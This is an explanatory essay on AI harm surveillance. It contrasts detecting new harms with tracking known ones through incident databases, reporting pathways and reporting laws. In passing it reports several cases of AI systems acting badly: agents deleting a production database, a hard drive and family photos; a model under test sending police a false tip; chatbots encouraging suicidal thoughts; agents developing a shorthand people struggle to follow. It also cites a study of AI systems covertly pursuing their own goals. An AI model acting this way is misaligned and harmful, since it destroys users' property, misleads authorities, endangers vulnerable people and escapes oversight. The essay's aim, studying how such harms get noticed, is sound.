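# Detecting versus tracking in AI risk surveillance systems

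## What separates detecting a harm from tracking one

AI risk surveillance is how societies and companies learn that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are causing harm. The term comes from public health, where agencies collect reports of illness to notice outbreaks and follow their course. Both kinds of surveillance involve tracking and detecting. Tracking means finding, counting or following further cases of a kind of harm that already has a name, such as fraud with deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person). Detecting means recognising a kind of harm that the surveillance system had no category for, or was not looking for, before that harm is widely known. A system that tracks known harms well can still miss new ones, because it counts cases using categories that already exist.

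Information about harm arrives through several channels. Public incident databases collect accounts of AI failures, mostly from the news. Reporting laws require companies to tell an authority about certain serious events. Some researchers gather users' own accounts from social media. Developers monitor how customers use their models, and after a first incident they can search stored logs for earlier cases. Evaluations and audits test a system for dangerous behaviour before or after its release. Whistleblowers and internal reports pass on what employees have seen. Forecasting platforms collect estimates of what may go wrong. Horizon scanning looks further ahead. *Emerging risks and horizon scanning*, a page on how the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) looks for new dangers in food, describes the target as early weak signals that do not yet appear in current research and media.

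### Incidents, near misses, hazards and exposure

Writers on AI governance disagree about what counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), requires actual harm, which can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as AI hazards. By contrast, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) counts a near harm as an incident and uses "issue" for harm "yet to occur or be detected". McGregor, Paeth and Lam edit the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors build mainly from news reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose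 AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also classes near misses as incidents.

Here, an incident is an event that caused harm, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. A chatbot's tendency to give wrong drug doses is a hazard. If it gives a wrong dose and a pharmacist catches the mistake, that is a near miss. If the patient takes the dose and falls ill, that is an incident.

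Wei and Heim point out that people notice incidents through their effects, but find a flaw that has not yet hurt or nearly hurt anyone only by looking for it, for instance through red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). A channel that waits for victims to complain will therefore find few hazards, however diligent its staff. Near misses are also far more common than injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, though nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI.

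Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and show why counting harms without it is misleading. They estimated that American users held about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of these harmful conversations grew by two thirds, but their share of all the conversations in which users sought such support fell from 60% to a third. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from one company's data, OpenAI's,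 to every chatbot on the market. Their uncertainty model gave only about 59% weight to the interpretation that exposure rose while harm per use fell.

### Salience

Salience is how much attention a harm already has from the press, the public or officials. Detection has to come before a harm is widely known, so salience is the benchmark for telling detection from tracking. It also causes errors through salience bias, a channel's tendency to record harms that already have attention and miss those that don't.

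Researchers who work with news-fed databases describe this bias in similar terms. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals, says such databases favour novel, emotive or deadly events over technical ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, says that harms such as dependency and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce a single reportable event, so they are probably under-counted. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' financial filings, adds that large English-speaking companies are over-represented. These are judgements about the limits of a dataset, not measurements of the bias.

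Self-driving cars make it easier to measure what an incident database misses, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database had no incident in 54% of the months, though companies reported at least one collision in every month. Part of the gap reflects a difference in scope, since the reports include minor bumps. The gap still justifies the paper's cautious definition of "No Evidenced Occurrence", the first of its six phases in the life of an incident type, as meaning that no incident has been found, which doesn't show that none has happened.

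### The dates in the life of a harm

Five dates describe how a harm becomes known:

- First occurrence is the day on which the harm first happens to anyone.
- First trace is the day on which some sign of it first enters any record, such as a chat log, a hospital chart or a complaint.
- Recognition is the day on which people working in a channel state that certain cases belong together as a kind. Each channel has its own recognition date.
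- Salience is the day on which the harm becomes widely known.
- Response is the day on which a developer, regulator or other body first acts against it.

Two intervals follow. Detection lag is the time from first occurrence to recognition by a given channel. Lead time is the time from that channel's recognition to the salience date, and it is negative when the channel came later. Writing F for first occurrence, R for recognition and S for salience:

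detection lag = R − F

lead time = S − R = (S − F) − detection lag

In the second line, lead time depends on how fast the press moves as well as how fast the channel works. The same lag can therefore give a positive lead time for a harm the press is slow to cover and a negative one for a harm it covers quickly. Lead times can be compared fairly only between channels that monitor the same harm.

Suppose an AI meal planner starts advising people to replace table salt with a potassium-based substitute, which is dangerous for anyone with kidney disease. The case and its dates are invented.

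| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March | The first user falls ill (first occurrence) |
| 12 March | A poison centre logs a call about the user under "dietary supplements" (first trace) |
| 20 May | A pharmacist at the centre notices that four callers used the same planner and circulates a warning (recognition by the poison centre) |
| 10 June | An incident database adds a local news story about one patient under "bad health advice" |
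| 1 July | National coverage begins and lasts more than a week (salience) |
| 29 July | The database's editors group several entries as a distinct kind of harm (recognition by the database) |
| 15 August | The developer changes the planner (response) |

The poison centre has a detection lag of 71 days and a lead time of 42 days, compared with 141 days and minus 28 days for the database. Only the poison centre detected the harm. The database's editors named a harm that newspaper readers already knew about, which allowed the editors to track it from then on.

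First occurrence is usually the hardest of the five dates to establish as events unfold. It is typically found later, when someone searches old files for cases that were not understood at the time, and each older case lengthens every channel's measured lag. Recognition also needs a test, because otherwise any vague worry could count. A reasonable test is whether there is a dated statement specific enough for a stranger to use to look for more cases. Lead time should still be reported with a count of false alarms, since a channel could be early on every harm by issuing warnings constantly.

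### Why an unread record is not a detection

Public health often dates detection differently. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) timed 41 outbreaks and similar events in five countries. The median time from emergence to detection was 6 days, and the longest was 157 days. They counted an event as detected on the day it was "first recorded by any source or in any system". *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* dates an outbreak's discovery to the earliest of a list of events, which can include a visit to a doctor.

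That convention suits measles or cholera, where the entry in the record is usually a suspected diagnosis and the next reader knows from the name what to do, but it works poorly for an unnamed harm. In the invented case, it would date detection to 12 March, two days after the first illness, because of a call that the centre had filed under the wrong heading. It would also credit the database with 21 days of lead time for a story that its editors had read as another piece of bad advice. The distortion would be even worse for chatbots, because a developer that stores conversations may hold a trace of a harm from the first case. Under a rule that counted traces, that developer would qualify as a near-perfect detector even if nobody ever opened the files.

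A record becomes a detection when a person, or a procedure that alerts a person, reads it as a sign of something new. Bochner and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The most common obstacle to detection in their study was low awareness or clinical suspicion among health workers, which accounted for 12 of 41 obstacles, compared with four for delays in laboratory confirmation.

Incident data can contain a signal years before an analysis reveals it, as happened with deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the monthly count of deepfake incidents for public attention and for the availability of the software, and found that the series shifted upward in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But their analysis appeared in 2026, long after deepfakes had become notorious. Finding a shift in hindsight shows what a channel could have detected, but it gives no lead time.

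### Fixing the salience date

Specialists, officials and the public usually notice a harm at different times, and the timing also varies by country. One victim's story may be widely known for months before anyone reports similar cases. A search for the name a harm eventually received will miss articles journalists wrote before that name existed.

Political scientists who study bursts of news have met the same difficulty. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, about a 2026 book by Amber Boydstun and co-authors, describes a media storm as a sudden surge of coverage that lasts at least a week and is so large that even people who ignore the news have heard of the event. *Two Faces of Media Attention*, an earlier work by Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave, found that online searches respond strongly to such storms, so search data is a useful check on a date taken from newspapers.

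This gives a workable rule for setting the salience date. The analyst chooses ten large national outlets and a list of phrases that describe the harm, including clumsy ones from before it had a name. The salience date is the first day of the first seven-day stretch in which stories about the harm as a kind, and not only about a single victim, appear every day. At least half of the outlets must carry such a story during that stretch, and online searches for the same phrases should rise at around the same time. These numbers are conventions, so the analyst must set them before looking at when the harm was recognised in any channel. The analyst should also repeat the exercise with a stricter and a looser threshold. If a channel's lead time changes sign between them, the harm was recognised in the channel and in the press at about the same time.

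Some harms never set off a media storm. For these, the analyst can report only that the lead time is longer than the time elapsed so far. The analyst should still keep these cases in the sample, because dropping them would leave only the harms that the press was willing to cover.

### Four kinds of novelty

A harm can be new in several ways, which make different demands on surveillance. EFSA calls a risk emerging if it comes from a newly identified hazard, or from unexpected new or increased exposure or susceptibility to a known one. The International Risk Governance Council's *A characterisation of emerging risks* distinguishes risks from technologies whose effects are not yet known, from systems whose interactions produce surprises, and from familiar technologies in a changed setting. For AI harms, four kinds are worth distinguishing.

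Some harms come about through a mechanism that nobody had described, so no search by category will find them. Wei and Heim note that capabilities can appear unexpectedly after a model's release and cause types of incident that nobody anticipated. The mechanism can also be an interaction between systems that are each well understood on their own.

When a known mechanism of harm appears in a new group of people, the wording of the existing category may exclude the new cases. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a search limited to teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance, where adult cases count only as partial matches. They advise analysts to revise the search question when partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, which gives a method built for tracking a limited way to detect harms.

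**A known harm at a new scale.** For this kind of harm, counting is the means of detection, provided that someone also measures exposure. First occurrence needs another meaning because the harm has been present all along. Bochner and colleagues solve the equivalent problem for endemic diseases by dating emergence from the day cases rise a predetermined amount above their usual rate.

A harm can be foreseen but not monitored. Researchers had shown that slight changes to a street sign could fool image-recognition software, and McGregor and colleagues give this as an example of an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. If an altered sign caused a crash, specialists would not be surprised, but police who did not think to examine the sign would log an ordinary collision. The risk would be new only to the surveillance system, which is comparatively easy to fix by adding a category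 for such crashes and checking for them.

### The case for tracking

Tracking is no less important than detection, because most harms are repeats and the thousandth victim of a familiar fraud loses as much as the first. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents, and Abraham and colleagues counted 296 deepfake incidents in it up to September of that year, about a quarter of the total. Salience bias inflates that share somewhat, because a database built from news reports is more likely to include a harm that has a name. But most harms also seem to be familiar ones in public health. Most of the 41 events that Bochner and colleagues reviewed were outbreaks of diseases with long-established names, such as measles, cholera and Lassa fever, and a new or unexpected pathogen hindered detection only once.

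Repeated incidents are useful evidence as well as a burden. McGregor and colleagues introduced the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one, partly to assemble large sets of inputs on which AI systems had failed. Developers can test later systems against these sets. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* similarly argues that regulators who know the types and frequencies of incidents can write better rules to prevent them from recurring.

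Tracking is also the only way to learn whether a remedy works. In Abraham and colleagues' analysis, the adjusted deepfake series fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 but did not fall comparably after broad government initiatives between 2022 and 2024. This comparison required a running count. It is observational, so other causes may have been at work.

Practitioners want such counts. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk; 90% rated the project's aim of measuring how known types of incident change over time as needed or greatly needed, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the method was sound. The sample was small, and the team had already consulted most of the people in it. Mengesha and colleagues also say that their method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". It can still help people who look for those mechanisms, because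 they need a record of usual rates to recognize an unusual rise.

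## Public incident databases: how entries are made, how late, and what they miss

The two best-known public collections of AI harms are the AI Incident Database, which people edit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which software compiles. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also points readers to AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The database and the monitor can add an entry about a harm only after someone publishes an account of it, because neither observes AI systems directly.

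### How a news story becomes an entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database starts when a contributor submits an article. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions up to about mid-2026. The 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them, an average of about 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most contributors submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading. Some also set up keyword alerts or search foreign news with translation software.

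An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. Under the AI Incident Database's editors' guide, the article must allege a harm or near harm involving an AI system, and editors do not judge whether the allegation is true. If the event already has an entry, the editor attaches the article to it. If not, the event gets its own number, title and date. It can be hard to tell where one event ends and the next begins, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the ambiguities editors face. Some entries cover several related events.

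The OECD's monitor has software in place of the contributor and the editor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process, which has five steps:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that carry an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". There are about 1,000 of these a day.
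2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then label each article separately from its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. It works from three articles, which the software picks by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
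5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and a model judges whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

The process runs daily on events one to four days old. In one place the OECD says this produces around 10 entries a day, and in another, 30. The monitor's running total (OECD 2025, since updated) was about 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026. That total overstates the number of separate events, because an article that appears after the four-day window is likely to start a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues found many duplicates, as well as stories about general trends rather than single events.

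Neither procedure includes a step for checking whether a case is a kind of harm that has no name yet. The monitor's similarity check merges coverage of the same event, but nothing links different events that share a cause. The first step also removes any story whose reporter did not realise that AI was involved. Simon Mylius, who worked on both the Abraham and the Mengesha papers, told TIME that the AI Incident Database's loose structure makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets".

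The closest thing to recognition is a roundup that Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, publishes every three months. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted 109 new entries into themes and noted a rise in failures by AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. Agents had deleted a company's production database, a user's entire hard drive and 15 years of family photographs. Atherton distinguished these accidents from cases in which attackers used agents deliberately. The description has a date, and a stranger could use it to look for more cases, so it would count as recognition. But someone else had already publicly reported every case in the group.

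### Harms that have not happened yet

The AI Incident Database's "issues" and the OECD monitor's "hazards" both cover harm that has yet to occur. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the monitor, hazards made up 5,312 of its 14,530 entries, or 37%.

The OECD monitor uses a language model to decide what counts as a plausible danger, and it displays the model's reasoning. In an entry on the funding of AI-enabled weapons, the reasoning is that the weapons "could plausibly lead to harm such as injury or death in conflict". The model labelled the story a hazard because nobody had yet been harmed. Another entry, from September 2026, covers a study by the startup Emergence in which AI agents in a simulated environment developed a shorthand that people had difficulty following.

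Because these categories don't require a victim and a single early article is enough to create a record, a hazard entry could appear well before a harm becomes salient. But someone must first describe the danger in print, and that person deserves the credit for detecting it. In the Emergence case, the startup's researchers did this. Readers looking for new dangers in the monitor would also have to pick them out from thousands of familiar hazards, such as weapons.

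### The six steps of the reporting pathway

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six steps. First, the harm must occur in a form that someone can notice. Second, someone must recognise it as an AI failure. Third, a record of it must exist and survive. Fourth, that record must reach someone who reports it. Fifth, the database must pick up the report. Sixth, the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

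Let p₁ be the share of cases that pass the first step, p₂ the share of those that go on to pass the second, and so on. The share of all cases that end up in the database is then

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Mengesha and colleagues give no figures for the steps, so the pass rates in this table are only illustrative.

| Pass rate at each step | Share of cases recorded | Average number of cases up to the first entry | Up to the third entry |
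|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at all six | 53% | 2 | 6 |
| 50% at all six | 1.6% | 64 | 192 |
| 5% at recognising the AI failure, 90% at the other five | 3.0% | 34 | 102 |

If two equally common harms have the pass rates in the first and second rows, respectively, the database will hold 34 entries about the first harm for every one about the second. An analyst comparing the counts would conclude that the second harm was rare.

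The third row is closest to the situation of a new harm, where the reporting system works well but few people suspect that AI is the cause. On average, 34 people suffer the harm before the database has one entry, and about 100 before it has three that an editor could compare. These averages assume that each case has the same chance of becoming an entry, regardless of the others. However, publicity about one case helps people recognise the next, an effect that drug safety specialists call stimulated reporting. Entries therefore accumulate quickly once the harm is known, but most earlier cases stay unrecorded.

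Mengesha and colleagues rank harms by how likely they are to be recorded in a public incident database. The chance is high for a chatbot in the United States whose shocking reply goes viral, or for a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. It is moderate for algorithmic bias that people challenge in court. It is lowest for a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes, when nobody can afford to challenge it and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually replaces the model "without the pattern ever being formally named".

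### How late the entries are

Abraham and colleagues measured the delay between an incident and the report about it. For self-driving cars, the mean was 170 days, but the distribution they fitted implies a median of only about 17 days, so most reports come fairly quickly and a minority come very late. Their method discards delays of more than five years, which shortens the tail.

Deepfakes were reported faster over time. Many incidents from before 2019 came to light several years after the event, but for incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days. Reporting appears to have been slow while the harm was unfamiliar and fast once journalists and contributors knew what to look for, as expected from a channel that is better at tracking known harms than detecting new ones. But some of the improvement is an artefact. A deepfake from 2024 that nobody discovers until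 2028 cannot appear in data that end in 2025, so recent delays look shorter than they are.

More time passes before an editor creates the entry. Atherton lists 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026, 144 of which have an incident date. Only 56 of those incidents happened in the same three months, while 35 happened earlier in 2026, 41 in 2025, and 12 before 2025, the earliest in 2020.

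Much of this delay comes from editors deliberately searching older news. After reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for cases that foreign outlets had ignored. The search produced 15 of the 148 entries, including 14 of the 25 under political influence operations. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. The batch therefore doesn't show that more than half of all political manipulation with AI took place in Kosovo.

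Searches of this kind also show that a published case can go unrecorded for years. In October 2022 a Kansas television station reported that a police lieutenant had used a network of licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page shows that the story entered the collection in September 2026, nearly four years later and within days of a similar case from California. The story had passed the first four steps of the pathway in 2022, so the delay was at the fifth.

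### A comparison with mandatory collision reports

California requires companies to report self-driving collisions within ten days, which provides a rare chance to check the AI Incident Database against a fuller record. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database's 75 self-driving incidents, which date from July 2014 to February 2025. The comparison starts in January 2019, and the paper gives its length as 85 months. January 2019 through February 2025 is only 74 months, so the paper's exact figures warrant some caution.

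The two monthly series are only weakly correlated (0.123), with one accounting for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Even with the best-fitting allowance for late reporting, which assumes that the database runs two months behind, the correlation is only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of their six phases, separately for each series. After "No Evidenced Occurrence", the phases run from rare occurrence through rapid expansion to an endemic stage, in which incidents are a persistent part of using the technology, and on to stages in which safeguards have reduced the harm. The rules for sorting use the level of incidents and whether it is rising. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

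κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The test was harsher than necessary because the two series could agree on at most 46% of the months. The other 54% had collisions but no database incidents. In the months when the database had an incident, the series agreed about a third of the time.

Turning points matter more to a regulator than monthly phases. An algorithm that looks for lasting changes in the level of a series found five in the collision reports, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. In the database, it found only the February 2021 and November 2024 changes, plus one in October 2022 that does not appear in the collision reports.

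Press coverage can make the number of incidents in a database rise even as the danger falls. Cruise, a robotaxi company, stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the following six months, the level of incidents in the database rose slightly because the suspension had prompted a surge of coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst relying on the database would have seen no sign that the danger had fallen.

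It is less clear how far these results measure what the database missed, because the two series cover different events and might not correlate even if both were accurate. The collision reports include minor bumps and come only from California. The database takes incidents from anywhere, and its most important ones for this subject include the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It also includes matters that are not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software and a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards a wildfire.

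Abraham and colleagues did not match the records one by one, which would have settled the question. But California's file held 793 collision reports, so even if all 75 database incidents were collisions in that file, the database would have captured fewer than one in ten. This is not a serious failing, because the database was never meant to list minor collisions, but it does mean that the monthly count can't be used to measure how safe the cars are.

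The texts of the reports were more useful than the count. In a separate exercise, Abraham and colleagues excluded the Tesla cases and those from outside California, then used their knowledge of the industry to interpret the rest. They identified three points at which the level of risk changed: Waymo's first collision in 2016, the arrival of Cruise's service in 2022 and its departure in 2023. Because they already knew the history of these companies, the exercise shows that the information was in the reports, but not whether a reader at the time would have picked it out.

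### Deepfakes and a break found in hindsight

Nobody has to report deepfakes, so for these Abraham and colleagues built substitutes for the missing data. They measured exposure by the number of stars that eight deepfake tools had on GitHub, a site where programmers share software and bookmark projects with a star. The weight of each star halved every 24 months. They measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake". A statistical model then estimated how many incidents to expect in each month:

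log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

The adjusted series is the logarithm of the actual count minus the logarithm of the expected count. It is positive in months when the database gained more incidents than expected from the trend, the available software and public interest. Its lasting rise begins in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged.

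The apparent year of warning depends on the settings of the analysis. When Abraham and colleagues varied how quickly the stars lose weight, the break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. Allowing more breaks had a larger effect. It put the main jump in January 2023, at the same time as the visible surge, and the 15 months before that looked no worse than 2017 to 2020. In every version, the later period was worse than the earlier one, but the raw count also shows that.

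The explanation that Abraham and colleagues give for the supposed break in March 2022 also fails, because it relies on software released more than a year later. They connect the break to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two free programs for swapping faces in videos. Roop appeared on GitHub in May 2023 and FaceFusion in August of that year. Both came out during the visible surge, so their release might help to explain the surge instead.

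No analyst working in March 2022 could have found the break anyway. The model estimates its trend from data up to September 2025, and the algorithm needs many months of higher values to distinguish a lasting rise from a brief spike. In the 15 months up to the end of 2022, the database gained fewer than one deepfake incident a month. Abraham and colleagues add that misuse before 2023 was scattered across obscure forums that reporters seldom covered, so some of the jump may reflect increased coverage.

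### How attention shapes the record

The OECD's *AIM* page accurately describes the monitor as an "automated media discourse monitor". Its four-day window captures the peak of coverage, and its summaries draw on highly ranked outlets. Its counts can change because the harm changes or because editors want to print different stories.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the monitor's entries into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It follows each theme's share of coverage over time: some gained, some came and went, and some declined. A theme's share can fall without the harm becoming rarer. If a theme goes from 100 of 1,000 entries to 150 of 3,000, its share falls from 10% to 5% while its count rises by half. The OECD also says that AI incidents as a whole seem to be getting more media attention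 but have fallen as a share of AI news, which could happen simply because other AI news grew faster.

Trends in the AI Incident Database also depend on what journalists choose to cover, so a fall in reports doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. Robots were among the most prominent subjects in its reports from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. In an analysis, the AI Incident Database interpreted this as a shift in what journalists found interesting.

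Abraham and colleagues tried to measure the effect of attention. In their deepfake model, a typical rise in searches (one standard deviation) went with 88% more incidents. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.12), and the cause could run the other way, since a notorious deepfake also makes people search for the word.

The database can also influence press coverage. In the roundup of February 2026, Atherton wrote that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale, attributing this to a "study" in its headline. Abraham and colleagues cite the episode as evidence of how much the public wants such pronouncements. A database built from news reports also helped generate more news on a subject it already covered heavily, and further stories of that kind become new submissions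 to the database.

### A few entries and millions of conversations

The gap between database counts and estimates of what is happening is widest for chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for cases in which a chatbot in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both about suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests and three were general accounts of the problem. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general accounts from the OECD matches, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

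Their estimate is about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, compared with these few entries in the databases. The gap shows that a database of events is the wrong tool for tracking harm that occurs in private and only occasionally leads to something a reporter can write about. It does not show that the databases missed millions of injuries. Most of the entries about individuals concern a death or serious harm, while the estimate counts every conversation in which the chatbot responded badly, and nobody knows how many of those ended in injury.

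Counting the harms within entries does not solve the problem. The software that Mengesha and colleagues used assigned between 10,014 and 110,025 harms to the 2025 entries, up from two the year before. Nearly all of the increase came from two of the general accounts, one of them about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The best evidence on the scale of the harm therefore came from the developer's own files and reached the database as a news story.

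The estimate starts with the number of Americans who use chatbots each week, which Mengesha and colleagues put at about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to users of all chatbots, then multiplied the result by the proportion of bad responses. They assumed this proportion was 60% until July 2025, 20% for two months after OpenAI released a new model, and 8% from October.

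Month by month, these inputs imply roughly 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 and almost the same number in December 2025. In between, the monthly figure rose with the number of users until July 2025 and then dropped steeply. The annual totals don't show this. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. Here it misses what may be the most useful fact in the data, that the problem was shrinking by the end of 2025.

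### Why better counts do not find new harms

Correcting for exposure and attention improves tracking. Between February and September 2025, the AI Incident Database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period that Abraham and colleagues examined. Their adjusted series was back near its long-run average because the stock of deepfake software had also grown. Deepfakes may have become less harmful per use, or GitHub stars may have stopped reflecting how much people use the software. An analyst with only the raw count would not know to investigate either possibility.

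But each correction works only if someone has already described the harm. Abraham and colleagues had to know that people search for "deepfake" to adjust for attention, and which programs to count to adjust for exposure. They selected incidents using categories that a language model had assigned from an existing list of AI risks. A new kind of harm would have been misfiled across several of those categories, and adjusting the counts for attention or exposure would not bring the cases together.

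The method of Mengesha and colleagues has a stricter version of the same requirement. It begins with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. Nobody can specify the event for a harm that has not been described, so the method will not find new mechanisms, as Mengesha and colleagues concede. Statisticians can estimate how many cases are missing from both of two overlapping databases, but only for a harm that is defined in both.

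Investigators can still use the corrections to decide where to look. If incidents in an established category rise faster than exposure and attention can explain, a new mechanism may be producing cases that look like the old ones. Confirming this would require reading the reports.

### The aim of preventing repeats

The people who run these databases mostly promise to help others learn from past incidents, rather than to detect new ones. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020 on the model of aviation accident records. The database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* sets out the idea that developers who can look up past failures will not repeat them. Developers will always fail to foresee some harms, and the database is meant to ensure that such failures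 "can only happen once". The OECD also wants policymakers to learn from past events.

By this standard a low capture rate matters much less, because a developer who wants to avoid a mistake needs one well-documented example, and more examples add little. The loose definition of an incident is also an advantage, because editors who accept any alleged harm can include cases that no one had listed as a risk. In an early analysis of the database, only 24% of incidents concerned physical health and safety, the area for which laboratory tests and certification already exist. More than half involved harm to social and political systems, psychology or civil liberties.

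However, the first example has to arrive in time to be useful, and the Kansas licence-plate case took nearly four years. It also has to reach someone who can act on it. Airlines and aircraft makers study accident records because they want to avoid accidents, and the makers of a robotaxi or a medical chatbot have similar reasons to study AI failures. Fraudsters have no interest in avoiding a repeat, and scams, impersonation and related fraud were the largest group in Atherton's list for May to July 2026, with 27 of the 148 entries. For harms like these, a record of past cases can help only the banks, platforms and police who might stop the next one.

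## Legal duties to report incidents

Companies often know about failures that no journalist has heard of, and a reporting duty can bring those failures to an authority. Such a duty specifies who must report, what event triggers the report, how soon it is due, who receives it and whether the public can read it. The trigger matters most for detection. The trigger in California's collision rule for self-driving cars is simple because a company can tell whether its car has hit something. Triggers are harder to define in laws on general-purpose AI, which have to describe events that may never have happened before.

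A reporting deadline often does little to shorten the total delay, because it usually runs from the day the company discovers the event. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives the example of an Anthropic model under test that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the time between detecting the tip and telling the police.

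### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | National market surveillance authorities | Original start date August 2026; the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
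| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
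| US federal process | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials | Announced in October 2026, details still in preparation in early November |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not specify how the harm must occur, so a death caused in a new way would count. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or probably did. The time limits in the table run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. A new harm can still go unreported, because a provider that does not suspect its system has no reason to treat an injury as an incident. *Whose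 Risks Count?* points out that the reports go to authorities, not the public.

The timetable for Article 73 is less settled than Article 55's. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so the reporting duty would have little to apply to until then.

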